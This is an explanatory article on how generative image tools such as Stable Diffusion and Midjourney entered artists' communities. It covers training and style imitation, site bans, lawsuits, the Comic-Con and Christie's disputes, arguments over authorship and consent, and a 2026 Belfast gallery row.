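# Generative AI art and professional creative communities: hostility, human-made-only spaces and proof of authorship

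## How AI-made images entered artists' communities

An image generator is a program, trained on a very large number of existing pictures, that makes a new picture from a written request or from another picture. Between April and August 2022, three of them (DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) became available outside research labs, and people were soon posting the results on the websites where illustrators and concept artists show their work and look for clients. Many of those artists wanted the pictures removed. The dispute, which is partly about money and partly about who counts as an artist, has since spread to conventions, publishers and art prizes. A practical difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell how a picture was made from the finished picture alone.

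### What artists get from their communities

Artists who sell their work depend on a fairly small set of places and people. They upload finished pieces to public galleries on portfolio sites such as ArtStation and DeviantArt. In commission markets, which run on dedicated websites or in forum threads, a client pays for a picture made to order, such as a portrait of a role-playing game character. Fan conventions usually have an artist alley, a hall or row of tables where artists sell prints and take orders from visitors. Art directors at game studios and publishers look through portfolios to decide which illustrators to hire.

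In all of these, an artist gets work by being visible. Most independent artists live on commissions and find customers by posting samples online, as Shan, Cryan and colleagues note in *Glaze* (2023), a paper on a tool meant to protect pictures from imitation. Of the more than 1,000 artists they surveyed, over 95 percent post their work online. A good portfolio piece can bring in a private commission one month and a studio job the next year, so reputation matters a great deal, and it is tied to an artist's name and recognisable style.

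Artists also use online communities to learn from each other. ArtStation gives them a place to trade feedback and a chance of finding work, according to The Mary Sue, an entertainment news site. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) describes art forums on Reddit as "communities of practice", a term from the study of learning for groups whose members improve at something by doing and discussing it together. For example, a beginner might post a drawing, hear from a more experienced artist that the shoulders sit too high, and try again. This exchange makes little sense if the beginner did not draw the picture.

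### How a generator learns a style

Developers need billions of captioned pictures to train an image generator. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. They searched a public archive of the web for images with alt text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines. They used an existing AI model to score how well each text matched its picture, then filtered out poor matches, very small files and duplicates, but not copyrighted work. Of roughly 50 billion pairs, 5.85 billion remained, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

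The generator learns from captioned pictures by removing noise added to them. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the version of this method that Stable Diffusion uses. The training software compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and adds random noise to the grid. The model then predicts the noise, using the caption, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. After an enormous number of rounds, the model can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a written prompt.

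An artist's name works like any other caption text in this process. If enough captions pair a name with one person's paintings, the model learns to associate the name with what those paintings have in common, and a request that includes the name will produce something similar. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many pictures are enough. The team took two sets of 400 art styles that varied widely in how often they appear in the training data, generated 1,000 pictures in each style, and looked for the frequency at which the output suddenly began to resemble the originals. The jump came at between 112 and 241 pictures, depending on the set and the version of Stable Diffusion. A few hundred pictures is an ordinary output for a working illustrator. The estimate is indirect, because the team compared different styles within finished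 models; training new models on varying numbers of pictures was too expensive. The team also relied on a single expert to check the art results against human judgement.

Artists with less work online can be imitated too. Anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion can "fine-tune" it, or train it a little further on a small, chosen set of pictures. Shan and colleagues found that as few as 20 works by one artist could be enough, and that fine-tuning took about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first widely known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it for others to use.

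Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes in a classical style, including illustrations for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. MIT Technology Review's interview with him, *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), reports that by September 2022 users had put his name into about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts. The count came from Lexica, a website that tracked over 10 million of the generator's images and prompts. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in around 2,000 or fewer. Rutkowski's name became popular partly because he had uploaded many high-quality pictures to ArtStation and written English alt text for his work, which helped people with poor sight and also supplied accurate captions for training. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had also offered his name in an example prompt.

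Rutkowski at first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for one of his pieces and found pictures that carried his name but were not his. In a year's time, he told the magazine, "I probably won't be able to find my work out there". He did not blame the people typing his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment". In Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It*, he complained mainly that the makers of the generators had not asked for artists' consent before collecting their pictures and letting users call up their styles by name. The 93,000 requests show how much people wanted pictures like his, but they are little evidence of lost income, and Rutkowski gave no figure for lost commissions in either interview.

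### The summer of 2022

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2 to a limited group of outside users in the spring of 2022. (*DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives the date as April in its text, but its timeline lists a first group of 200 in March.) On 20 July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list to a beta with paid credits (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Midjourney, a smaller competitor, opened its own beta on the chat service Discord the following week. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney*, it charged $10 a month for 200 requests with four pictures each, or a little over a cent per picture.

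Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August and, unlike with the other two, people could run it on their own computers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that the company gave the model away as a file, with a licence that allowed commercial use. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. OpenAI could refuse a request or close an account, but no company could control what people made with Stable Diffusion on their own machines. This mattered to artists because hobbyists could now fine-tune the model on a particular artist's work.

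The first big row began within days. Jason Allen, who runs a tabletop games studio in Colorado, had made hundreds of pictures with Midjourney and entered one, printed on canvas, in the state fair's art competition. It won the $300 first prize for emerging digital artists. Allen had disclosed the tool by submitting the picture as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but Roose reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (2022) that the two judges did not know what Midjourney was. Both said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. Artists on Twitter were furious, and some called the entry a kind of cheating. Allen replied that he had won and "didn't break any rules".

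Websites started to ban AI-made images in September. The Decoder (2022) reported bans by the animal-character art gallery Fur Affinity, the animation and art site Newgrounds and a new gallery called Inkblot, followed soon after by the picture agency Getty Images. In December artists filled ArtStation with protest images over its decision to allow AI-made work.

Openly AI-made pictures were rare in artists' forums throughout this period. In the 57 Reddit art forums that Matatov and colleagues examined, posts whose creators said they had used a generator peaked in August 2022 and then declined. These posts and those that drew accusations of AI use together made up less than 0.5 percent of all image posts in the data, which run to the end of 2023. The count misses AI-made images that were neither disclosed nor suspected.

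### What counts as AI-made

The Colorado fair's rules admitted any artistic practice that used digital technology, which covers both painting with a stylus and typing prompts into Midjourney. Much of the later argument has been about how to word such rules better.

An AI-made image, like Allen's, is one that a generator produced wholly or in large part. AI-assisted work is mainly the work of a person who used generative AI for part of it. For example, an illustrator might ask a generator for ten castle layouts, pick one as a reference and then paint the castle by hand. Ordinary editing features, which are older, crop a picture, blur a background or shift the colours. They change what is already there according to the artist's settings and add no new content learned from other people's pictures.

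The difficult cases lie between these categories. In 2022 OpenAI added a feature called Outpainting, which continues a picture beyond its original edges. Most people would call a hand-painted landscape AI-assisted if the artist used Outpainting to add a strip of sky, but probably not if it filled three quarters of the canvas, and there is no agreed point at which the label changes. Photo-editing programs now also put generative tools in the same menus as ordinary ones. Undisclosed AI use means presenting AI-made or AI-assisted work as if its maker had used no generative AI, regardless of how much was used.

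In 2022 viewers could often tell that an image was AI-made by looking at it. When MIT Technology Review asked Stable Diffusion for a wizard fighting a dragon in Rutkowski's style, it returned one wizard with no head and spikes for arms, and a dragon with a single wing. The leading generators of late 2026 seldom make such mistakes, so moderators can no longer count on finding a mangled hand. These generators can draw convincing hands and readable lettering, keep a character recognisable from one picture to the next, and change one part of an existing image from a plain written instruction.

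### The copyright cases

Most of the main lawsuits by artists and image owners over AI training were still open in December 2026. A group of artists filed the oldest American case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023, and it is proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt. The judge has set no trial date, but on 29 September 2027 he will hear arguments about whether the artists may sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). EVOX, which licenses car photographs, is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 of them. The defendants argue that training was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss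 EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, and in August 2026 they were resisting its attempt to narrow the case, as Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The same month, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta but allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. In England, the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim in 2025 that Stability AI had infringed its copyright, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

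### Art worlds and boundary work

Artists' communities have had to make their own rules in the meantime, and two ideas from sociology help describe this. Howard Becker used "art world" for the network of people, practices and tools that shapes how people make and value art. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to queer artists facing generative AI. For example, one person paints the illustration on a fantasy game card, but an art director writes the brief, earlier painters established what a dragon in this genre looks like, a software company made the brushes, and players decide which cards are worth collecting. On this view, a generator adds a new tool and can also change what several of these people do and whether anyone pays them for it.

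Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the ways scientists set science apart from what they regard as non-science. Sociologists now use it for how any group decides and defends who and what belongs to it. Fur Affinity's ban is an example. In a notice that Vice quoted, the site told its members that generators "sample other artists' work to create content" and that allowing the results was not in the community's best interests. "Sample" is a loose technical description, since a generator does not normally assemble its output from pieces of stored pictures. But the notice clearly distinguished members, who make their own art, from generators, which it presented as dependent on other people's.

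Artists disagree about where to draw that boundary. Many want to keep AI-made work out of their communities because generators depend on pictures that companies took without consent, and now compete with the artists who made those pictures. Others see the generator as one more tool and would judge a picture only by its quality. Still others would admit AI-made work as long as the uploader labels it, so that viewers and clients can decide what to look at and pay for.

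## The case for keeping AI-made work out

Artists who want AI-made work kept out of their galleries, markets and conventions give several reasons. Some concern how companies built today's image generators, while others would apply to any machine that makes pictures on request, however its developers obtained their training data. The difference matters for rules because training a generator only on licensed pictures would resolve some of these objections but not others.

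Taylor and colleagues recorded many of these reasons in interviews with 15 American artists who identify as queer. They recruited the artists in spring 2024 by sharing a web form on Reddit and Twitter that invited people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI. Six strongly disliked it, three disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight had never used it. The group included illustrators, fan artists, a ceramicist and a game developer, and only the game developer earned a living mainly from art. Those who gave their age were between 20 and 33. The interviews show in detail how critics reason, but the group was too small and self-selected to show how many artists agree with them.

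Surveys of artists' views on AI art give mixed results. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed answers from 252 practising American artists. Sixty saw AI art purely as a threat, 44 purely as a good thing, and 55 agreed that it was both. Only 17 of the 252 were digital artists or illustrators, whose work generators imitate most directly. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals and found that almost all disliked generative AI, though most were recruited through artists' own online networks.

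### Consent, credit and payment

Companies trained image generators on artists' pictures without asking, crediting or paying the artists. Taylor's interviewees called this "stealing", "theft" and "scummy". One fan artist compared it to tracing, which is taboo in fan-art communities without the original artist's permission. Some artists do publish "bases", template figures meant for others to draw over. The copying is much the same in both cases, but using a base is acceptable because its maker agreed to it.

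The lawsuits won't settle the matter for many artists, partly because their communities already have rules about what members may do with each other's work, and those rules don't depend on copyright law. Even if American courts decide that training is fair use, a forum could still treat training the way it treats tracing.

Jack Conte, who runs Patreon, a website where fans pay creators directly, has focused on payment. In March 2026 he argued that AI companies should seek agreements before using individual creators' work, as they do for work by Disney or Warner Music, Fortune (2026) reported. The companies often reply that they need no permission because their use is "transformative", meaning that it turns the originals into something new.

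There is some evidence that the training process bothers people outside the art world too. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the psychologist Ionela Bara describes three experiments with 100 participants each. In the first, participants rated AI-made pictures based on the work of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short explanation of how a generator learns from art images and captions, including artists' names. These participants found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when somebody made money or won acclaim from them, but no less attractive. The explanation did not mention permission, so participants may have assumed that the artists hadn't agreed, or they may have disliked something else about the process.

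### Competition

Artists object that image generators compete with them while depending on their unpaid work. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who is suing several image-generator companies, said in 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* that studios used to hire artists for long projects that included storyboards and early designs. Now, she said, a studio may generate the early ideas itself and ask the artist to paint over them, so even artists who are still hired lose part of the job. In an Association of Illustrators survey, almost half of UK illustrators had lost work to generative AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

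Taylor's interviewees worried mostly about other people's livelihoods rather than their own. One expected managers to start asking for a week's work in two days. Several had little objection to AI pictures made for private use but became uncomfortable when money was involved. Another thought the fear of replacement would disappear if artists did not depend on their art for income. This suggests that the economic argument gives a commission market or an artist alley a good reason to exclude AI-made work, but has less force in a hobby gallery where nobody is selling anything.

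### Art as a relation between people

For many of the interviewees, making art is a way to do something with or for other people. One man crochets presents for his friends, partly because he thinks American men are not taught to appreciate their friends. The ceramicist gives away pottery as a reminder of affection. A fan-fiction writer came to understand that she was queer through other fans' stories and pictures. These works matter partly because a particular person made them, and interviewees felt that using a generator breaks that connection to the maker.

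Keith Haring, who died from AIDS in 1990, left his *Unfinished Painting* incomplete to represent how the disease interrupts lives. In late 2023 a social media user posted a version that an AI image generator had filled in, and many people found it disrespectful. Filling in the empty canvas removed the point of the picture, however well the new part matched the old.

Rob Biddulph, a British children's illustrator, complained in October 2026 of "a sort of soullessness" in the AI-made posters he sees in shops and cafes. According to TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight that artists can afford to*, he objects to their lack of personality rather than their quality, so better generators would not resolve his objection.

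The argument may not require a ban. One interviewee said he would like a photorealistic picture if it were a photograph, but would be amazed to learn that somebody had painted it in acrylics. Another accepted machine embroidery because the people who make it don't pass it off as hand embroidery. Both need to know how a piece was made, and they could learn that from an honest label.

### Beginners who give up

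People usually draw badly for years before anyone pays them. If a generator can produce a polished picture in seconds, and studios need fewer juniors, beginners may decide that years of practice aren't worth it. Communities built around learning would then slowly run out of beginners.

The evidence that AI is driving beginners to give up art is very thin. One illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues found it demoralising to see "younger artists giving up because they don't see a future in art", but that is one person's impression, and beginners also quit for reasons unrelated to AI. The numbers of applicants to illustration courses or first-time uploads to portfolio sites would be a better test. Even if the worry is correct, keeping AI-made work out of a forum would not bring back junior jobs at studios. It could still help a little, because beginners there would not have to compete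 with generated images for attention.

### Why labels don't satisfy everyone

From at least 2024, the art show at San Diego Comic-Con, a large annual convention, allowed AI-made pictures if exhibitors labelled them, did not sell them, and said so if the prompt had asked for another artist's style. In January 2026 artists noticed the rule and protested. Within a day the organisers had replaced it with a ban on material that AI had created "either partially or wholly", as 404 Media reported.

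The old rule already required disclosure and barred the sale of AI-made work, so the protesters objected on other grounds. Tiana Oreglia, a comic and concept artist who wrote to the organisers, called the policy a slippery slope towards normalisation. Ortiz objected that the pictures would take up space next to work by people who had struggled to get in. She also thought that the film and games companies that attend the convention would take its approval as a sign that artists were replaceable.

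Events at Comic-Con support this argument only weakly. An organiser told Oreglia that the ban on sales was meant to discourage AI submissions, and Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* points out how long the rule had stood without complaint. If the art show had been full of generated pictures, somebody would probably have noticed sooner. Neither outlet reports how many AI entries there were, though, and a convention's example could influence studios without changing its own art show much.

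### The Christie's auction

The dispute over normalising AI art had already reached the fine-art market. On 7 February 2025 Christie's announced Augmented Intelligence, the first sale devoted entirely to AI art at a major auction house. The 34 lots were made in very different ways. One was a 1987 drawing that Harold Cohen made with his own program, AARON. For another, Sougwen Chung fed data from a brainwave headset and a body-tracking camera to a painting robot, according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025). Several recent pieces were made with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, according to a Christie's web post cited by ArtDependence.

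An open letter calling for the sale to be cancelled appeared the next day. It alleged that many of the works came from models trained on copyrighted pictures without a licence, and that Christie's support "rewards and further incentivizes AI companies' mass theft of human artists' work". The letter had 3,576 signatures when Porterfield (2025) reported on it in *Thousands call on Christie’s to cancel AI art auction in open letter*, and more than 6,000 when Smithsonian magazine published *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie’s Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*. Ortiz, one of the first to sign, said a sale at such a famous house "basically normalizes what I consider theft".

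Christie's refused to cancel the auction. A spokesperson said that the artists all had established practices and were using AI to enhance them. Christie's also said that they had used AI in a controlled way, with data from their own inputs. That describes some of the lots but is hard to reconcile with those made in Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Nicole Sales Giles, Christie's director of digital art, defended the training itself in Michigan Public's *Christie's AI art auction inspires protests* (2025): "That's influence. Not theft." She did not consider the copyright questions about commercial models to be the auction house's responsibility.

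Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for fair data sourcing, estimated that at least nine or so of the works relied on models trained without permission. He did not blame the artists, but suggested that Christie's withdraw those works. His proposal fits the consent argument better than the letter does. Refik Anadol's *ISS Dreams*, for example, used 1.2 million images taken from the International Space Station, all from public NASA datasets, so lack of consent is no reason to cancel its sale. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cancel culture strikes Christie’s auction of AI art* (2025) also criticised the letter for naming no specific artists or works. Ortiz, however, objected to normalisation, and for that objection the problem is the prestige of the whole event.

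Some of the artists in the sale also responded. Mat Dryhurst resented that a debate about companies and state policy had come to focus on individual artists. Sarp Kerem Yavuz argued that a generated picture draws on millions of others, so no one artist can claim a meadow or a knight as theirs. His argument is reasonable for common subjects like meadows but weaker for prompts that name an artist, since a few hundred captioned pictures can be enough for a generator to reproduce that artist's style.

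The auction ran from 20 February to 5 March. Brady (2025) reported in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000* that 28 lots sold for $728,784, including $277,200 for Anadol's piece. Christie's low estimate for the sale was $600,000, but that excluded the buyers' fees counted in the total. The published prices are consistent with a 26 percent fee, which would put the total before fees at about $578,000, slightly under the estimate. Sales Giles said that the results confirmed the artists' influence, and Christie's reported that 37 percent of registered bidders were new to the house. The letter did not stop the sale, and Brady suggests that the publicity may have done it no harm.

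Public galleries have continued to show AI-made work. *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* (May, 2026) describes a commission by the artist and designer Es Devlin that put generated images on the London museum's walls. About six weeks later, May's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (2026) covered another row, over a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art.

### How artists refuse

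Many artists who hold these views try to act on them in their own work, most commonly by not using generators. An illustrator in the queer artists' study called this a "deliberate" choice, and another participant felt guilty for once asking a chatbot to explain a technical idea. The interviewees saw abstaining as solidarity with other artists, though one person's abstention makes no difference to an AI company's income.

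Other tactics require a greater sacrifice. The ceramicist no longer posts art online and shows it only in person. The ceramicist didn't trust companies to respect an opt-out and worried about pictures on a forgotten blog from 2013. Somebody who needs commissions can hardly do the same. Some fan-fiction writers leave their work up with a request at the top not to use it for AI training, although the participant who described this doubted it would stop anybody.

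Professionals also have to deal with AI features in software they already use. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one designer had not updated Photoshop "in ages" and kept having to turn off new features. An illustrator had stopped using Adobe's programs for fear that clients' pictures would become training data.

Some freelancers choose their clients with AI in mind. One illustrator and comics artist said that many customers came partly because of a policy of not using generative AI. Stonemaier Games, publisher of the board games Wingspan and Scythe, has taken a similar position as a client. The company says in *Generative AI?* that it wants people to build its products "from the ground up", but supports artists who touch up illustrations with common Photoshop tools. Employees have less choice. One respondent's former boss said that staff who wanted a future in the company needed to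 embrace AI.

### Would a licensed generator be acceptable?

The consent argument would not apply to a generator trained only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid. The fan artist who made the tracing comparison said such a generator would be more ethical. Another agreed, but worried that people would use it to make sexual or derogatory pictures that the contributing artists would hate.

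From May 2024 to January 2026, the video-editing company Kapwing ran Tess, a marketplace where each AI model imitated one consenting artist, who was to receive half of the model's revenue. Kapwing's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* gives the results of 325 cold emails to artists. About half did not reply, 22.4 percent firmly refused, 20.8 percent were interested but never committed, and 6.5 percent joined. Some who refused said that no AI could be ethical or that art should be made by hand. Others did not want just anybody using their style ("I don't want it used by a cigarette brand") or feared attacks from fellow artists.

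This shows that payment did not win many artists over, but it isn't a clean test of the consent argument. Kapwing built Tess by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on billions of pictures without permission. An artist who cared only about consent still had a good reason to say no. The money was also poor in practice: Tess took in about $12,000 in total, and no artist earned more than the advance. New start-ups such as Pippa now also market themselves as more ethical than their competitors, according to *Is paying artists enough to convince them to embrace AI?*

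Even when a model is trained on licensed work, the artists may not have consented. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, explains that licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, who may not be the person who made the work. If an illustrator has sold all rights in her paintings to a games publisher, the publisher could license them for training without asking her. A community that cares about artists' consent would therefore have to check who signed the agreement.

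Most of the other arguments would still apply if every artist whose work was used to train a generator had consented. A licensed generator could still undercut an illustrator who refused to contribute, although she could no longer complain that its makers had used her work to do it. The relation argument and the worry about beginners would be unaffected. The normalisation argument depends on the others, since the spread of a practice matters only if something else is wrong with it. An artist who objects solely to the lack of consent should be willing to admit pictures from a properly licensed generator. One practical difficulty is that moderators usually can't tell from a finished picture which generator made it, so they would have to take the uploader's word.

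### Does the case cover AI-assisted work?

The consent argument applies almost fully to AI-assisted work, because it concerns how companies built the tool. If using Stable Diffusion is wrong, painting over an image it generated doesn't make that use acceptable. Few of the interviewees were that strict. One science-fiction writer would never use generative AI for her stories but had used it to look things up and edit pitch letters. The illustrator who had deliberately avoided generators thought it reasonable for animators to use AI if it made their job a bit easier. These artists were protecting the part of the work they regarded as the art itself, which has more to do with the relation argument than with consent.

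It is harder to say whether work counts as AI-made when AI is used only for early ideas and references. Larian, the studio behind the video game Baldur's Gate 3, angered fans by using AI at this stage. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the studio's head said that it uses AI to explore references, "just like we use Google and art books", and to make rough compositions. Artists then replace these with original work, so by this account players see nothing AI-generated.

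Many concept artists reject the comparison between image generators and Google. Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* describes interviews with a dozen of them, all of whom said that image generators had made their work harder, even when used only for reference. Clients become attached to the first polished picture they see and then turn down better ideas that don't resemble it. Film composers have long had the same trouble with the temporary music that directors use while editing. Artists also can't research a generated reference further. They can find out where a photographed suit of armour came from and look for similar pieces, but a generated suit has no such history and may make no sense from behind.

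Most of these complaints are about pictures that clients bring, but Larian described artists experimenting with the tools themselves, so the complaints only partly answer its defence. They still show that a generator can influence a picture that contains no generated pixels, and a rule about the finished file would not cover that influence.

A few of the interviewees would even welcome some wholly AI-made images, as long as they looked like nothing a person would make. One fan artist enjoyed the "pretty freaky" results of early generators, in which "you could see a machine struggling to comprehend stuff", but lost interest when the programs became good at imitating ordinary illustration.

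## The case for accepting AI-made work

Artists who work with image generators, and the curators who exhibit their work, usually argue first that these artists are authors. They say that someone who decides what a picture should show, rejects most of the results and edits the rest has made something, even if software produced the marks. They add that critics once dismissed photography in similar terms, and that a ban on generators shuts out people who have no other way to make pictures. A defender of AI art can agree that companies should have asked artists before training on their work and still think that galleries should judge each picture on its merits.

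### Choosing, directing and editing

Johnny Sheridan, a photography graduate whose generated images caused a row in Belfast in the summer of 2026, said that creating them took "far more than pressing a button". A photographer who wants generative AI to disappear agreed with him in Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*. The writer argued that going back and forth with a generator until the result matches an idea in your head is a form of creativity, much like building the image in Photoshop.

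Artists have long taken credit for work that other people carried out. From the late 1960s, the American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that assistants then drew. When Henri Matisse was too ill to stand at an easel, he cut shapes out of painted paper and told assistants where to pin them. Museums treat LeWitt and Matisse as the artists because they made the important decisions.

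Whether someone who uses an image generator is the artist depends on how much of the picture they decide. Describing the picture, rejecting drafts and asking for changes isn't enough by itself, since a client who commissions a portrait does all of this and nobody calls her the artist. Someone who types "a knight at sunset" and takes the first result leaves the face, the armour and the composition to the generator, while someone who sketches the layout, regenerates the hand a dozen times and repaints the sky has decided a good deal of the picture. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in January 2025, concluding that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control to be authors, but that copyright can protect what a person adds, changes or arranges.

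Authorship doesn't settle the complaint about consent, though. LeWitt's assistants agreed to do the drawing. A person can be the author of a collage made from photographs they had no permission to use.

### The photography comparison

In 1859 photographers in Paris could exhibit next to the Salon, the official art exhibition, though visitors had to use a separate entrance. The poet Charles Baudelaire, who reviewed the Salon that year, called photography a refuge for any painter "too ill-endowed or too lazy to complete his studies". He thought industry was invading art, and that a public that mistook exact copying for beauty would let it. He would accept photography only as a "very humble servant" of the sciences and arts, useful for illustrating a traveller's album or preserving a crumbling manuscript.

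Complaints about lazy prompters and greedy technology companies sound much like Baudelaire's complaints about photography, and he was wrong to deny that photography could be art. But his main objection was that a camera only copies what is in front of it and leaves no room for imagination, which hardly applies to a program that can depict a castle that never existed.

The comparison with photography is weakest on training data. The inventors of photography needed no paintings to make a camera work, but the developers of Stable Diffusion needed billions of captioned pictures, including work by illustrators who now compete with its users. Human artists also learn from each other's pictures, as defenders often point out. But a student who spends five years studying Greg Rutkowski's paintings becomes one more competitor, while a generator that has learned his style can serve everyone who types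 his name.

The history of photography also offers little reassurance about income. Portrait miniaturists lost most of their trade to cheap photographs within a few decades, and museums' later acceptance of photography as art did not help them. Photography also gained acceptance largely as a separate medium with its own galleries and prizes, so a watercolour society can turn away a photograph without insulting the photographer. The precedent is therefore a good reason to give AI-made work a place somewhere, but a much weaker reason to admit it to an illustrators' portfolio site.

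Sheffield Hallam University made a narrower historical argument for its exhibition of AI-made UFO pictures by the artist Robinson. Photographers have experimented with illusion for a century, and Robinson does not try to hide that his images are artificial. This argument sets a stricter standard than most portfolio sites apply to paintings, because it treats AI as a legitimate medium when an artist uses it critically and with some knowledge of that history.

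### Yavuz's letter to the Pope

Sarp Kerem Yavuz, who had defended AI art during the Christie's dispute, returned to the subject in October 2026. Earlier that month, Pope Leo XIV had written on social media that the difference between art and the output of a machine that draws on millions of other people's images is "ontological" before it is aesthetic. He meant that they are different kinds of thing, even when they look alike.

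In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, Yavuz (2026) rejects the division between human artists and artists who use AI as false. He places generators in a long line of tools that began with the brush. He admits that they can produce images without purpose or craft, but points out that people can also take blurry, over-exposed photographs with a digital camera on autofocus. He argues that artists choose how much to control their tools. He adds that many artists use generators to expose the biases of AI, although a work need not comment on AI to deserve recognition.

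Two of his examples involve technology with an uncomfortable past. Richard Mosse photographed guerrilla fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film, which turns green plants magenta. The US military had developed the film in the 1940s to detect camouflage. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from screenshots of Google Street View. Google's engineers had programmed the cameras to map streets, and the art came from Rafman's choice of images.

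The Pope's objections go beyond craft. His encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, described AI as a powerful amplifier of disinformation and discussed the power of Picasso's *Guernica* (Harris, 2026). In an earlier message, he objected to masterpieces of music, art and literature becoming training material, according to USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*. In support of his distinction, a Commonweal essayist argues that artists who removed themselves from their work in the past did so through a deliberate and risky act, whereas an algorithm "risks nothing, loses nothing".

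Yavuz and the Pope could both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. The Pope's post contrasts art with what a machine can generate, while Yavuz describes what a person can do with the machine. His examples are less helpful on the use of "millions of images created by others". Mosse's film stock was a military invention, but making it did not require other photographers' pictures. Rafman did use images he hadn't made, but they came from Google's mapping cars, not from artists he was competing with for commissions.

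### Who gets to make pictures

Image generators let people make pictures when they don't have time for the years of practice that drawing well takes, or can't hold a pen steadily. A person with severe tremor can describe a scene aloud, look through the results and ask for changes. A hobbyist who has designed a board game but can't afford an illustrator can see what her characters look like.

Disabled people disagree about whether accessibility is a good reason to accept AI-made work. In September 2024 the organisers of National Novel Writing Month, an annual writing challenge, said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones". This angered many writers, including disabled writers who resented the suggestion that they needed AI. Some disabled painters use other methods, such as holding the brush in the mouth, but that doesn't help someone who has tried those methods and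 can't use them. A community could make exceptions for disabled members, but it would then have to ask members about their health.

Critics of the bans also call them gatekeeping, saying that established artists are deciding who counts as an artist and protecting their own trade. That is partly true, as sociologists who study boundary work would expect. But groups often restrict methods for ordinary reasons, and most people affected by a ban could still submit something they drew. Generator users also have forums reserved for AI art, although those are less useful for meeting art directors. The gatekeeping charge is more convincing when artists harass people for using a generator at all, which goes beyond enforcing a submission rule.

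### What early adopters produced

If generators open up art, artists who adopt them should make more work or more original work. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee tested this in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), using more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators produced 25 percent more work, and each view of their pictures became 50 percent more likely to lead to a "favourite", the site's version of a like.

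The results for novelty were less encouraging. Zhou and Lee measured how much each picture's subject matter and visual style differed from those of earlier pictures. Adopters' most original subjects became more original over time, but their average subject became less so. Their visual style became less novel both on average and at its most original. A few people seem to have used the tools to explore strange ideas, while many others made rather similar pictures.

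These results come from the early years of public image generators, and today's programs follow instructions much more closely. The artists also chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from other artists in ways the comparison did not account for. Viewers can favourite a work for free, so favourites are weak evidence that anybody would pay for it.

### The row in Belfast

Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery in Northern Ireland, showed Sheridan's images from 4 June to 23 July 2026 in an exhibition by nine Ulster University graduates, according to Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026). His series, *Galatea*, follows a failed romance between a man and his robot girlfriend. In one picture, the man holds up baby clothes while she looks him over. Sheridan wanted to ask whether AI makes misogyny worse or merely reflects it. Using a generator let him show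 the biases he was satirising.

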